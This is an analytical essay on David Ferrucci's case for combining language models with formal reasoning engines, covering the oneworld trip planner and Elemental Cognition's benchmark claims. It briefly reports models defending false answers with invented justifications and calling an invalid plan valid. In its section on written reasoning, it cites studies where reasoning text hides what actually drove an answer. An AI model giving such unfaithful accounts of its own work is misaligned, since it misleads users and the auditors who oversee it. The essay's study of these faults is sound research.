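# David Ferrucci's case for pairing language models with formal reasoning engines

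## Why Ferrucci says language models should not reason alone

David Ferrucci is an American computer scientist who has spent most of his career on programs that answer questions in ordinary language. He led the IBM team that built Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to the Center for Global Enterprise's biography *Dave Ferrucci, Ph.D*, he left IBM in 2012 for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he helped lead its AI strategy, and in 2015 he founded Elemental Cognition, which builds AI for complicated business decisions. He later founded a non-profit, the Institute for Advanced Enterprise AI, which works with companies on AI systems whose decisions they can check. He also joined Unqork, which sells tools for building business software without writing code. In October 2025, the company listed him as Chief Technology and AI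 Officer among its appointments of the past twelve months (Unqork, 2025), and its *Meet our Leadership Team* page still gave him that title in August 2026.

Since ChatGPT appeared, Ferrucci has argued that businesses should use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind it, for language and leave the reasoning to a reasoning engine, or solver. An LLM is a neural network that its developers train on text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. It writes fluently on almost any subject, but it sometimes presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, which people in the field call hallucination. A solver is a program that derives answers from stated facts and rules by fixed logical or mathematical procedures. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules are called neuro-symbolic AI.

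Ferrucci held a version of this view before LLMs existed. In Life Stories' *David Ferrucci Interview* (2024), he traced it to the period after Watson, when he wanted to build AI that would "separate language, logic, and data". He recalled that other question-answering systems of Watson's time got about 35% right on an easier version of the task, while winning at *Jeopardy!* took 75% or better. Watson also had to estimate how likely its answer was to be right before it pressed the buzzer, because a wrong response loses points. That experience probably influenced his later complaint that LLMs sound equally sure of themselves whether they are right or wrong.

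Ferrucci made the case most fully in three articles on the website of his company, Elemental Cognition. The first is *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Complex Reasoning*. The second is about the demand for complex reasoning that LLMs have created among businesses but cannot meet by themselves. The third, *The LLM Sandwich*, is named after the design he favours. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM colleague, credits all three to him. The articles are undated, but in the third Ferrucci mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and promises a comparison with it "soon". Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues (2024), with Ferrucci as last author, published that comparison, *Beyond LLMs*, on 12 February. The series therefore dates from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, and his criticisms of LLMs in it describe the models of that time.

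### The argument in five premises

1. Natural language is ambiguous. Ferrucci's example is the instruction to take one dose of a medicine "bi-weekly". That can mean twice a week or once every two weeks, so two careful patients could differ by a factor of four in how much they take. People usually fill such gaps from shared experience, and they may never find out that they filled them differently. He had made the point years earlier about Watson, telling Gradient Flow that language is "very ambiguous, very uncertain".

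2. A formal language fixes what each expression means. In logic, mathematics or program code, rules settle the one correct reading of an expression and how that reading feeds into the next. Anyone who writes the prescription as code has to choose an interval, say 14 days, and the program will then use 14 days on every run.

3. An LLM predicts text and does not apply rules of that kind. It "reasons", in Ferrucci's scare quotes, by predicting what a person might say next, given what people have said in similar contexts. He grants that a model can pick up logical patterns from its training text. But no finite set of text guarantees the right pattern on the next problem, and when the model fails, nobody can easily find out why. He compares this to a compiler (the program that turns code into something a machine can run) that randomly misreads a correct program now and then.

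4. The people who rely on an answer often cannot tell that it is wrong. Ferrucci met a client who used an LLM to answer customers' questions. The answers were fluent, some were simply false, and the model defended the false ones with invented justifications. The customers did not know the subject well enough to tell them apart and believed both.

5. Complex business problems need long chains of exact steps, and a single error breaks the chain. Ferrucci means planning a supply chain under shifting constraints, for instance, or deciding on a major investment. He excludes sudoku and the word problems of school tests.

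Ferrucci therefore concludes that a reasoning engine, rather than an LLM, should find the answer when a mistake would have serious consequences. The LLM should translate between people and the engine.

The evidence for the fourth premise is thin. It consists of one unnamed client's experience, with no error rate or description of the task, so it shows what kind of harm can happen but not how often. The premise also applies more widely than Ferrucci needs it to, because a customer who cannot spot an LLM's mistake cannot spot a mistake in a reasoning engine's rules either, at least from the answer alone. Elemental Cognition's *The power of adding precision and logic to Large Language Models*, a company post from the early months of ChatGPT, states the worry better when it says that the responses sound authoritative "even when they are wrong in obvious or, even worse, subtle ways".

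The third premise combines two claims: that an LLM cannot guarantee its conclusions, and that it is therefore unreliable. The first is true, because nothing in next-word prediction forces a conclusion to follow from its premises. But the lack of a guarantee does not show that the model is unreliable. To predict well what a careful accountant would write at the bottom of a column of figures, a model has to get the sum right, by whatever internal means. How often it does so has to be measured and cannot be inferred from how it was trained. Repeatability does not ensure correctness either, since a program with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time.

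Ferrucci anticipates the reply that developers could simply improve the model. In the second article he discusses the usual remedies: more training data, further training on specialised material, retrieval-augmented generation (which lets the model consult documents before it answers) and chain of thought (which has it write out intermediate steps). He thinks they mostly widen a language system's vocabulary, or restrict what it can say, without making it capable of complex reasoning. He gives no measurements for this, and later models have weakened his claim about chain of thought. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, the immediate results included better performance in mathematics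 and coding, and most new LLMs now work this way.

Ferrucci's second argument does not depend on LLMs being bad at reasoning, and it has held up better than his first. Programs that do exact logic and arithmetic already exist, so he sees little reason to train a neural network to imitate them. He jokes that this is like brushing your teeth through your ears, which might work, but never as well as the direct route. Marc Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that an LLM that cannot count the letter r in a word can still write a one-line program that does. A better LLM can do the counting unaided, but Brooker estimates that this costs about a million times as much per example as running the program. By this argument, even an LLM that reasoned perfectly would be wasteful, at least for tasks that an ordinary program handles well.

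In the Life Stories interview, Ferrucci also said that language, logic and knowledge are different things that "get conflated in the LLMs". Suppose an LLM wrongly tells a traveller that a ticket allows a stopover in Tokyo. The error may come from misinterpreting the question, using an incorrect fare rule, or combining true facts badly. Because one network does all three jobs, its answer does not show which one went wrong. If separate parts do the jobs, an engineer can check the formal translation of the question, the stored fare rule and the inference. This argument would keep some of its force even if faults became rare, because engineers would still need to find and repair them.

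Wladawsky-Berger supports the argument with evidence from biology. He cites the neuroscientists Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, who argue that people use language mainly to communicate and that complex thought does not require it. Brain scans show that tasks such as arithmetic do not engage the language areas. Wladawsky-Berger says that Elemental Cognition's design separates language from reasoning in the same way. The analogy is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because the finding concerns human brains. A network that learned from text might organise itself differently, or might develop its own division of labour without anyone building a separate engine.

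### The compounding-error calculation

Ferrucci illustrates his fifth premise with a calculation that assumes an LLM gets each step of a problem right 90% of the time, which he calls charitable. Its accuracy would fall to 35% after 10 steps and to 12% after 20, the number of steps he considers typical of complex business problems.

The arithmetic is correct. If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.9, that gives 0.349 for ten steps and 0.122 for twenty. But the result depends heavily on the 90% figure.

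| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps right | All 20 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step gets through 20 steps 98% of the time. To reach 99% over 20 steps, it needs about 99.95% per step, the twentieth root of 0.99. The calculation gives the accuracy each step needs for a problem of a given length, but it does not prove that LLMs cannot handle long problems. Ferrucci's 90% is an illustration, not a test result. The formula does support him in one respect, because any model, however good, becomes unreliable if the chain is long enough. At 99.9% per step, a model gets through a thousand steps only 37% of the time.

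The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A model that handled nine problems in ten perfectly and got every step wrong on the tenth would be 90% accurate per step, as in Ferrucci's example, yet it would finish a 20-step problem correctly 90% of the time. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to go wrong in several places at once. Steps also differ in difficulty. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs*, which describes a project with aims close to Ferrucci's, says that models "solve hard math problems and then fumble trivial logic". If that is right, a single figure for accuracy per step doesn't show which steps are most likely to fail, which is most of what a business would want to know.

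The second assumption is that the model never corrects its errors. According to RealKM (2025), reasoning models "can revisit and revise earlier steps". Suppose a model errs on 10% of steps but then repairs nine out of ten of those errors, without spoiling any correct step. Its effective accuracy per step rises to 99%, and its chance of getting 20 steps right rises from 12% to 82%. If it repairs 99 out of 100 errors, that chance rises to 98%. These gains depend on the model detecting its own mistakes, and it may well miss a mistake on the second look for the same reason it made it.

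An outside check avoids that difficulty. For many of the problems Ferrucci has in mind, checking a proposed answer is much easier than finding one. For example, a short program can confirm that a staff roster gives nobody two shifts at once. Ferrucci's own pessimistic model solves a 20-step problem 12% of the time. If it tries again whenever the checker rejects an answer, and the attempts are independent, it will need about eight attempts on average and will succeed within 20 attempts more than 92% of the time. This approach has limits, since a checker that can tell whether a roster is legal may be unable to tell whether it is the cheapest one. It also partly concedes Ferrucci's point, because the checker is itself a piece of formal reasoning, though it can be much smaller than a full reasoning engine.

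Ferrucci would answer that 98% is not good enough for problems where the outcome "needs to be 100% accurate", because a system can't guarantee that if each step is less than 100% accurate. This is a fair argument for a solver that works from correct rules. But a business cares about the accuracy of the whole system, and the one he proposes also includes LLMs.

### Where the ambiguity goes

In the second article, Ferrucci says that because an LLM relies on natural language, its answers inherently carry that language's ambiguity and imprecision. This doesn't follow, because a system can take in vague language and produce exact output. Programmers do this, and so did the LLM in Brooker's example, which turned a request in plain English into code with only one meaning. Ferrucci agrees near the end of the first article, where he calls LLMs "a brilliant and incredibly powerful tool for translating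 natural language into formal languages", and his own design depends on their ability to do this.

Ferrucci's argument therefore requires LLMs to be reliable at translating rules into logic but unreliable at reasoning. These claims are consistent because encoding one rule is a short task and combining two hundred rules to find the best schedule is a long one, so his calculation of how errors compound gives a reason to expect more failures in reasoning. But the calculation also applies to translation. If an application needs 20 rules and an LLM encodes each one correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 are correct is 12%, the same figure he finds unacceptable. Even a flawless engine would then usually be reasoning from at least one wrong rule.

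People who work with solvers know this problem well. Bocconi University's *More Math Smarter AI* identifies the modelling step, where someone puts a real decision into correct mathematical form, as the bottleneck that keeps optimisation software from wider use. *Knowledge Authoring with Factual English, Rules, and Actions* (2024) reports that automatically extracting logical facts from unrestricted English was "still too inaccurate to be used for reasoning", while restricted forms of English were hard for people to learn. The extraction tools it names, OpenSesame and Google's Sling, are older than ChatGPT, so this finding probably says little about how well an LLM can do the same task in late 2026. But it does show that the weak point of any hybrid system is the translation from English into logic.

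Moving the ambiguity into the translation gives Ferrucci a better chance of catching it. An LLM that reasons in prose may interpret "bi-weekly" differently from one conversation to the next. In a hybrid system, somebody interprets it once and writes the result down, so a pharmacist can read it before any patient does. Elemental Cognition relies on this kind of review and also has the engine test the written rules for logical consistency. That test would not help here, because a dose every 14 days and a dose twice a week are both consistent. To choose between them, someone has to know what the doctor meant or ask.

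## How the LLM sandwich works and what it can explain

Elemental Cognition turned Ferrucci's division of labour into a design it calls the LLM sandwich, which places a reasoning engine between LLMs. An LLM helps people write the specification, which consists of the problem's facts, rules and goals. The reasoning engine finds the answer, and an LLM handles the conversation with the user.

The best-documented application is a planner for round-the-world tickets that the company built for the airline alliance oneworld. A ticket covers up to 16 destinations within a year, and Elemental Cognition puts the number of possible city combinations at about 10³⁴. Each trip must also obey the fare rules. Under the rules oneworld (2018) published, a traveller may cross the Atlantic and the Pacific only once each and, with some exceptions, may arrive in each continent only once. Chu-Carroll and colleagues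 report that, as late as 2020, human travel agents booked the vast majority of these trips because existing online tools could not guide customers through the rules.

### From fare rules to an itinerary

First, an author who knows the rules describes one in ordinary English, and an LLM rewrites it in Cogent, a restricted form of English that a compiler can turn into logic. In Earley AI Podcast's *The Future of Neurosymbolic AI with Erdem Özcan* (2024), Özcan, a vice-president at Elemental Cognition, compared this to an assistant that writes program code on request. But Cogent is still English, so the author can check the LLM's version against the original without knowing a programming language.

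*Machines as Thought Partners* (Gelfond, Balduccini and colleagues, 2023) prints some of the Cogent text behind the planner, including the sentence "At most 4 international transfers can be located in any country." *CNL2ASP* (Caruso, Dodaro and colleagues, 2023) presents related academic work, a tool that translates another restricted form of English into the same kind of logic.

The compiler checks Cogent text for errors and reports any inferences it needs to make to interpret the text. Chu-Carroll and colleagues recommend that writers declare types and relationships explicitly to avoid incorrect inferences.

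The company built its engine on Clasp, a solver for answer set programming (ASP). An ASP programmer describes what a solution must look like and leaves the search to the solver. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) gives a standard example of a rule: X flies if X is a bird, unless there is evidence that X is a penguin. If someone later adds that Tweety is a penguin, the solver withdraws its conclusion that Tweety flies. This suits fare rules, which are full of exceptions. Programmers can also set out choices, forbid combinations or name a quantity to minimise. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies every rule and contains nothing the rules do not support.

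To find a solution, the solver makes a choice and works out the consequences. When it runs into a contradiction, it traces which choices caused it and records a rule against that combination. It can then discard large groups of candidates without trying each one, so a problem with 10³⁴ combinations may still be solvable. The engine uses no machine learning, according to Özcan.

Once the specification is ready, the platform generates a set of commands that other software can use to add facts, remove them or ask for the best solution. When a traveller types "replace Rome with Berlin", an LLM maps the words to these commands. The planner restates how it interpreted the request and shows the route on a map, so that the traveller can correct a mistake. The engine then returns an itinerary or identifies the rule that blocks one, and an LLM puts the result into English. Google Cloud's *oneworld*,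 a case study of the project, adds that Google's Gemini models both interpret the requests and write the replies, and that the engine uses a database of current flight schedules.

Steve Lohr's *New York Times* article, excerpted in *Elemental Cognition is ready to deploy hybrid AI technology in practical systems* (2022), dates the planner's introduction to April 2022, before ChatGPT. At that time, earlier machine learning programs proposed the formal statements. The company has since been able to replace those programs with LLMs and keep the same reasoning engine. It expects better LLMs to understand more ways of phrasing a request, but their role in the system to stay the same.

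Customers seem to have found the planner useful. oneworld (2023) reported that its users were four times as likely to create a bookable itinerary as users of the standard interface, and Google Cloud quotes a fivefold increase in conversions. Neither figure separates the effect of the reasoning engine from the effects of the conversation, the map or a better website overall.

### Three cities and one rule

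Suppose a traveller wants to fly from New York to London, Paris and Tokyo and then home, entering each continent only once. The specification needs the location of each city, a choice of order, the limit on entries and a goal, such as the shortest total distance. In ASP, one line can express the limit for Europe:

`:- enters(A, europe), enters(B, europe), A < B.`

The line is a prohibition because nothing stands to the left of the `:-` sign. It forbids any two flights, A and B, from both entering Europe. A flight from London to Paris doesn't count as entering Europe, because it starts there. The three cities can be ordered in six ways.

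| Order after New York | Entries into Europe | Valid? | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, Paris, Tokyo | 1 | Yes | 26,500 km |
| Paris, London, Tokyo | 1 | Yes | 26,600 km |
| Tokyo, Paris, London | 1 | Yes | 26,500 km |
| Tokyo, London, Paris | 1 | Yes | 26,600 km |
| London, Tokyo, Paris | 2 | No | 30,700 km |
| Paris, Tokyo, London | 2 | No | 30,700 km |

Four orders are valid. The shortest is London, Paris, Tokyo, tied with its reverse, so the engine could return either. While searching, it could also derive that Tokyo cannot come second, which rules out both invalid orders at once.

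If the traveller insists on London, then Tokyo, then Paris, there is no solution. The engine can report that the flight from Tokyo to Paris would enter Europe a second time, and the traveller can change the order or drop a city. Elemental Cognition gave ChatGPT a longer list of cities and a simplified version of the same rule. ChatGPT produced an itinerary that entered both Europe and South America twice, and described it as entering each continent once. This was one attempt with an early model, so it illustrates the kind of error the company had in mind but is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

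### When the specification is wrong

Elemental Cognition promises "provably-correct answers". The engine can prove that an answer follows from the specification, but not that the specification matches the airline's rules or the traveller's wishes. If a rule is wrong or missing, the engine will solve the wrong problem, even though its reasoning is valid.

This could easily happen in a nurse-scheduling example by Gelfond and colleagues. Three nurses cover three shifts a day for three days, and one Cogent sentence forbids giving a nurse more than one shift a day. If the author forgets that sentence, the engine could assign one nurse, Andy, all three shifts on Monday. In Özcan's spoken version of the example, the limit is two shifts a day. As with the "bi-weekly" dose, a consistency test cannot show which limit is right.

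The planner's own rules contain a subtler case. The 2018 fare rules allow two arrivals in Asia when one of them is for travel between the Southwest Pacific and Europe or the Middle East. In the Cogent sample, the exception applies if one flight goes from the Southwest Pacific to Asia and another goes from Asia to Europe, which describes only the westbound journey. Suppose a traveller flies east from Tokyo to New York, London, Singapore and Sydney, and then home to Tokyo. The trip arrives in Asia twice, and the Singapore stop lies on the way from Europe to the Southwest Pacific, so the 2018 text appears to allow it. But an engine that had only the sample's printed sentences would reject the trip because no flight goes from Asia to Europe.

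The working planner may well handle this correctly. Gelfond and colleagues printed only a sample of the rules, and oneworld may have changed the rule after 2018. The mismatch is still easy to miss, because the Cogent sentence reads naturally and looks wrong only when compared with the original.

Elemental Cognition has measured how often an LLM makes mistakes of this kind, though in a research prototype and without Cogent. In *LLM-ARC* (2024), Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues had GPT-4 translate short logic problems into ASP and write tests for its translations. In the best version, every program compiled, but about 12% of the final answers were wrong. Some of these errors came from ideas that ASP expresses poorly rather than from misreading. The tests helped, but Kalyanpur and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that the tests capture the intended meaning. *LOGICPO* (2025)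 also reports that logic software can detect errors of syntax and logic, but that errors of meaning are harder to find, especially when the answer happens to be right.

Newer models translate better. Ishay and Lee's best system, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro and let it revise its programs using the solver's output, averaged 93.9% on a different set of puzzles. Models released since then probably do even better.

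The company relies on reviewers to catch the remaining errors. In Lohr's account, an airline expert read the machine-generated statements as a final check. Chu-Carroll and colleagues say that a reader can validate each Cogent sentence independently, however long the specification. This makes Cogent easier to review than program code, and reviewers should catch most sentences that are plainly wrong. They are much less likely to notice that a sentence is missing. Checking each sentence separately may also fail when rules interact, as the limit on arrivals in Asia and its exception do. Kalyanpur and colleagues, from the same company, say that logic programs need tests partly because of "long-distance interdependencies across rules". They were writing about ASP, but Cogent compiles into the same kind of logic.

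The traveller's confirmation catches misread requests, such as Paris, Texas, in place of Paris in France, but not mistakes in the fare rules.

Chu-Carroll and colleagues concede that their systems have "a higher development cost than prompting an LLM". They offer the Cogent assistant and the automatically generated dialogue as ways to reduce it. For oneworld, the company showed a prototype within weeks and took six months to build and deploy the application. Someone also has to notice when sentences in the specification are out of date and change them, though changing a sentence of Cogent is easier than changing code. Mwenenzi, a contributor to the travel forum FlyerTalk, lists versions of the fare rules dated July 2025, December 2025 and February 2026.

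### What the engine can explain

Chu-Carroll and colleagues say the engine can produce a full "reasoning graph" for a valid plan and identify the exact constraints that an invalid plan violates. A reasoning graph connects a conclusion to the rules and facts that support it. In the three-city example, it would connect the verdict on London, Tokyo, Paris to the requested order, the locations of the cities and the limit on entering Europe. The researchers assessed these explanations only informally.

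To explain why a conclusion follows, Kalyanpur and colleagues' program adds the opposite of the conclusion to the specification and looks for a minimal set of rules that produces a contradiction. Removing any rule from the set would remove the contradiction. The explanations listed the general rules but not the particular facts, such as which flight entered which continent. The researchers proposed adding these facts later.

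The engine can show that an itinerary obeys each rule, but it is harder to explain why that itinerary is the best one, because the engine has to rule out all the alternatives to show that no shorter trip exists. A person can check the whole table when there are six orders, but a proof covering 10³⁴ combinations may be far too long for anyone to read, even if another program can verify it.

The explanation also goes back only as far as the specification. slhu82 (2024) quotes another FlyerTalk user who tried to plan a trip from Tokyo with two stops in Jakarta. The planner displayed a message that a trip may not include two stops there without a visit to another city in Asia. When the user added Hong Kong, it displayed another message that only two stops were allowed in the continent where the journey began. The second message matches a limit in oneworld's 2018 rules, but the first has no obvious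 counterpart there. The user asked whether the planner was applying the fare rules or had "just a limitation". The messages identified the constraints but not whether they came from the fare rules. A link from each Cogent sentence to the paragraph it came from would have helped.

A reasoning graph therefore provides less than the "total decision transparency" that Elemental Cognition advertises. It records how the engine got from formal statements to an answer, but not why an LLM interpreted a request as it did, why an author chose one wording of a rule over another, or what the specification leaves out. It also does not guarantee that the output LLM reports the result accurately. The company quotes Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer at Ferrucci's former employer Bridgewater, who says that the system "explains its logic formally". In investment, that would show which assumptions led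 to a recommendation but not whether they are true, which is often harder to establish.

A decision is auditable if an outsider can check afterwards how it was reached. The graph alone is not enough for this, because an auditor would need the version of the specification in force that day, the flight data, the traveller's words, the commands that the LLM derived from them and the final message. The sandwich makes it practical to save each of these separately. Google Cloud says that the oneworld system logs live sessions for error analysis, but does not say whether anyone outside the project can inspect the logs.

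Such records would help users like frozen_elephant (2024), who complained that the planner showed a trip as valid under one fare and then rejected it under another fare's mileage limit. Mwenenzi, in *Advice on simple RTW ticket*, warns that the online tool's error message "can have no link to the real error". These are reports from individual users, and customers have no way to tell whether the fault lies in the booking software or the reasoning engine.

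### The written reasoning of language models

Reasoning models also leave a record, the text they write while working on a problem. Unlike the engine's graph, this text can cover how the model interpreted the request as well as the steps that followed. But it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Researchers often test this by changing the input, for example by repeating a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the text has left out something that influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently did this. It also cites a 2026 study of "performative" reasoning, in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) adds cases in which a model corrected a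 mistake internally but left it in the text.

Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, meaning their text better reflected what drove their answers, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one benchmark. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, written reasoning also tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. This matters for Ferrucci's case because models are most likely to need written reasoning for long planning problems. *Position* (2026) proposes using tests of faithfulness as training goals, which might make models more faithful, but stresses that nothing guarantees faithfulness at present.

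The engine has a clear advantage here because its graph consists of the rules and facts from which the conclusion follows, so nobody has to run experiments to find out whether the explanation was made up afterwards. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to know whether an itinerary is legal can check the flights against the fare rules and ignore the model's account. A faithful account matters more when the question is about causes, such as whether a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode. If no rule or fact behind the refusal involves the postcode, then the postcode played no part in the engine's inference, but it could still have influenced an LLM that summarised the application into facts for the engine.

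This advantage exists only where someone can express the problem formally. *Lie to Me* likewise says that earlier work translating reasoning into symbols avoids the faithfulness problem on structured tasks but does not extend to open-ended ones. The doubts about written reasoning also still apply to the LLMs inside the sandwich. If an auditor asks one of them why it turned "a few days in Asia" into a stop in Tokyo, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice. The auditor would do better to compare the traveller's words with the command the engine received.

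## What Elemental Cognition's own tests found

Elemental Cognition published three tests of its approach in 2024. The best known, from February, compared three of its applications with GPT-4 on planning problems. The other two, from June, covered medical research questions and short logic problems. All three used versions of GPT-4 as the baseline. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

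### The comparison with GPT-4

The February test used constraint satisfaction problems, in which a planner must find a combination of choices that satisfies a set of rules. Chu-Carroll and colleagues took the problems from three applications: Projecto, a prototype that assigns employees to projects; the oneworld trip planner; and Classpath, which works out which courses a student should take in the remaining semesters of a degree. A university was already using Classpath.

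For the workforce test, the researchers drew random groups from a pool of 20 projects and 10 employees and discarded combinations with no solution. For the travel test, they took itineraries from the planner's logs, kept the home city and shuffled the rest. For the degree planning test, they took a valid transcript in each of eight business majors, deleted the last one to five semesters and asked for a plan to fill the gap. GPT-4 received the business rules in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's request.

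A valid plan obeys every rule, and an optimal plan is the best of the valid ones, such as the shortest route or the fastest way to complete the projects. In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to recognise that a plan was invalid and then repair it.

| Task | Cases | Valid plans | Optimal plans | Invalid plans recognised | Recognised plans repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 87 | 46% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
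| Travel | 137 | 77% | 51% | 75% | 47% |
| Degree | 40 | 10% | 10% | 42% | 7% |

The company's own systems scored 100% on every measure. In its press release, Elemental Cognition compared that result with the accuracy of "one of today's most well-known LLMs", which fell from 32% to 12% as the tasks got harder.

The 32% depends on the scoring rule. Elemental Cognition reports that it gave optimal plans full credit and valid but non-optimal plans half credit. GPT-4 therefore got 23% for workforce planning (half of 46%), 64% for travel (51% plus half of the other 26%) and 10% for degrees, which average 32%. Full credit for every valid plan would have raised the average to 44%, and credit for optimal plans alone would have lowered it to 20%. Because travel had the most cases and the best scores, GPT-4's plans were valid in more than half of the 264 cases overall. Half credit seems harsh if a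 traveller would happily accept a valid route that is slightly too long, but GPT-4 did poorly at degree planning under all three rules.

The 12% refers to the hardest cases. The published table gives 13%, all of it from travel, since GPT-4 produced no valid plan for the hardest workforce and degree cases. The difficulty bands probably divide the range of difficulty rather than the number of cases. GPT-4's plans were valid in 11% of the "80% most complex" workforce cases. If those made up 80% of all workforce cases, the overall figure could be at most 29%, but it was 46%. If the bands do divide the range of difficulty, at least about 39% of the workforce cases were in the easiest band, and the 46% would overstate GPT-4's ability.

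The repair figures rest on very few plans. GPT-4 recognised 1 of 47 invalid workforce plans, 15 of 20 invalid travel plans and 15 of 36 invalid degree plans. Of the plans it recognised, it repaired seven travel plans, one degree plan and no workforce plans. The company reported that GPT-4 repaired 18% of invalid plans, but that is the average of the three sets' repair rates, counting only plans GPT-4 had already recognised as invalid. It repaired eight of all 103 invalid plans, or 8%, so the reported figure overstates its success. Chu-Carroll and colleagues don't explain why the travel set has only 20 plans when GPT-4 had produced about 32 invalid ones.

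### How the design affected the scores

Chu-Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the company tested its engine on the kind of problem it was built to solve. A sound solver working from correct rules is guaranteed to get such problems right. The 100% score therefore mostly measures the specification and the LLM that turns a request into commands, since those are the parts that can fail.

The test conditions made errors less likely in both the rules and the LLM's interpretation of requests. Two of the three applications were already in use, so their developers had had time to correct the rules. The researchers say that the LLM's interpretation is highly reliable for "straightforward user requests", and the test requests, made from a list of cities or semesters, were very straightforward. They don't say who or what judged the plans. If the judge relied on the same specification as the engine,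 it would have counted a mistake like the one-directional rule about Asia as correct.

Even at face value, a perfect score on 264 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. For the 40 degree plans alone, the limit is about 7%. Both figures assume that the cases are a fair sample of real use. These limits matter because Ferrucci criticizes LLMs on the grounds that they cannot reach 100% on problems that require it.

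GPT-4 had to work from its prompt. Chu-Carroll and colleagues mention no code tool or solver that it could use. That is a fair test of Ferrucci's claim that a language model should not reason alone, but it doesn't show whether a business needs this company's platform or could use any solver. *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language* (2024) offers limited evidence on that question. On a different set of constraint problems, LLMs that reasoned step by step in text solved 8%, and they often failed because they overlooked a possibility. Told that four people stand between Bob and Alex in a line, for example, they considered only the case where Bob comes first. When GPT-4 instead wrote the constraints in Prolog, a logic programming language, and left the search to the software, it solved all of them. These were short puzzles, not business applications, but the company still left out the comparison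 most worth making, which was GPT-4 with a freely available solver.

Elemental Cognition had also put far more preparation into its own system, spending months on the oneworld application and giving GPT-4 only a prompt. The researchers accept that better prompts could have improved GPT-4's results to some extent, and they tried one themselves.

That experiment tested travel planning, which the researchers had reduced to ordering the cities because live flight data was hard to supply to the LLM. They say the real complexity comes later, when the traveller picks dates and flights. In the reduced task, a trip that finishes one continent before starting the next is usually valid. When the researchers replaced the fare rules in the prompt with an instruction to group the cities by continent, GPT-4's share of valid plans rose from 77% to 84%. The difference is about ten itineraries, so some of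 it may be luck. The result suggests that a rule of thumb was enough to do fairly well on the test and that GPT-4 gained little from the full rules, as Ferrucci would expect of a system that does not really apply rules.

The repair test used only invalid plans that GPT-4 itself had produced, so GPT-4 may well have been prone to overlook the same mistakes again. Since every plan was invalid, a program that rejected everything would have scored 100% for recognition. The researchers did not measure how often either system rejects a good plan. They also report that when GPT-4 correctly called a travel plan invalid, it mostly named the wrong reason, so its 75% score overstates how well it understood the rules.

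Ferrucci also cares about repeatability. The researchers noticed that their systems always gave the same logical output for the same input, but they did not test this systematically. It is almost certainly true of the engine, but less obviously true of the LLM that interprets the request first.

### Cora and facts from documents

In the planning tests, people had already written down the rules. In medicine or economics, much of the relevant knowledge is scattered across thousands of documents, and somebody or something has to extract it first. Elemental Cognition built Cora (Collaborative Research Assistant) for this harder case. *Multi-step Inference over Unstructured Data* (Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

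Before anyone asks a question, LLMs read a collection of texts, such as medical papers, and extract relationships from each passage. From one sentence they might record that the protein IL-33 activates the NF-κB signalling pathway by binding to a particular receptor. When a user asks how one thing affects another, an LLM picks out the main concepts. A search program then looks for chains of relationships that connect them, working forwards from the cause and backwards from the effect, while an LLM estimates which partial chains are likely to meet. The result is a causal map in which every link has a source. The reasoning engine works out what follows from the map, using general rules about causes that the company wrote in Cogent, and an LLM writes up the answer.

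If the map shows that a chemical change to DNA reduces production of the protein BDNF, and that BDNF helps neurons survive, the engine can combine the two links and conclude that the change makes neurons less likely to survive. In an economic example, Cora weighs the upward and downward pressures on bond yields in an emerging market where growth is falling and inflation is high. The user can delete a link or change its weight, then rerun the inference. Kalyanpur and colleagues did not score the economic answers.

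The preliminary results cover 25 questions based on real ones from medical researchers. Elemental Cognition tested Cora, GPT-4 Turbo without a search engine, Perplexity (which searches the web), and Elicit (which searches scientific papers). Experts then checked each claim in the answers against its cited source.

| System | Claims per answer | Citations to invalid sources | Claims with a real citation | Claims the source supports | Claims both supported and relevant |
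|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.5 | 43% | 48% | 25% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 3.6 | 0% | 22% | 21% | 10% |
| Elicit | 4.0 | 4% | 96% | 83% | 70% |
| Cora | 5.0 | 0% | 100% | 94% | 85% |

Cora came out ahead, but these tests measured whether a reader could verify a claim, not whether it was true. A correct statement without a citation counted as unsupported, so GPT-4 Turbo, which had no sources to search, was bound to score badly. Elicit is the more informative comparison. Cora led it by 11 percentage points on supported claims and by 15 on claims that were both supported and relevant.

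Part of that lead may come from the procedure, which gave the experts at most five minutes to verify each claim. Cora highlights the relevant passage, but users of the other tools had to find it in the paper themselves, so an expert could more easily run out of time on Elicit's claims. Kalyanpur and colleagues do not say how many experts took part or whether they knew which system had written each answer.

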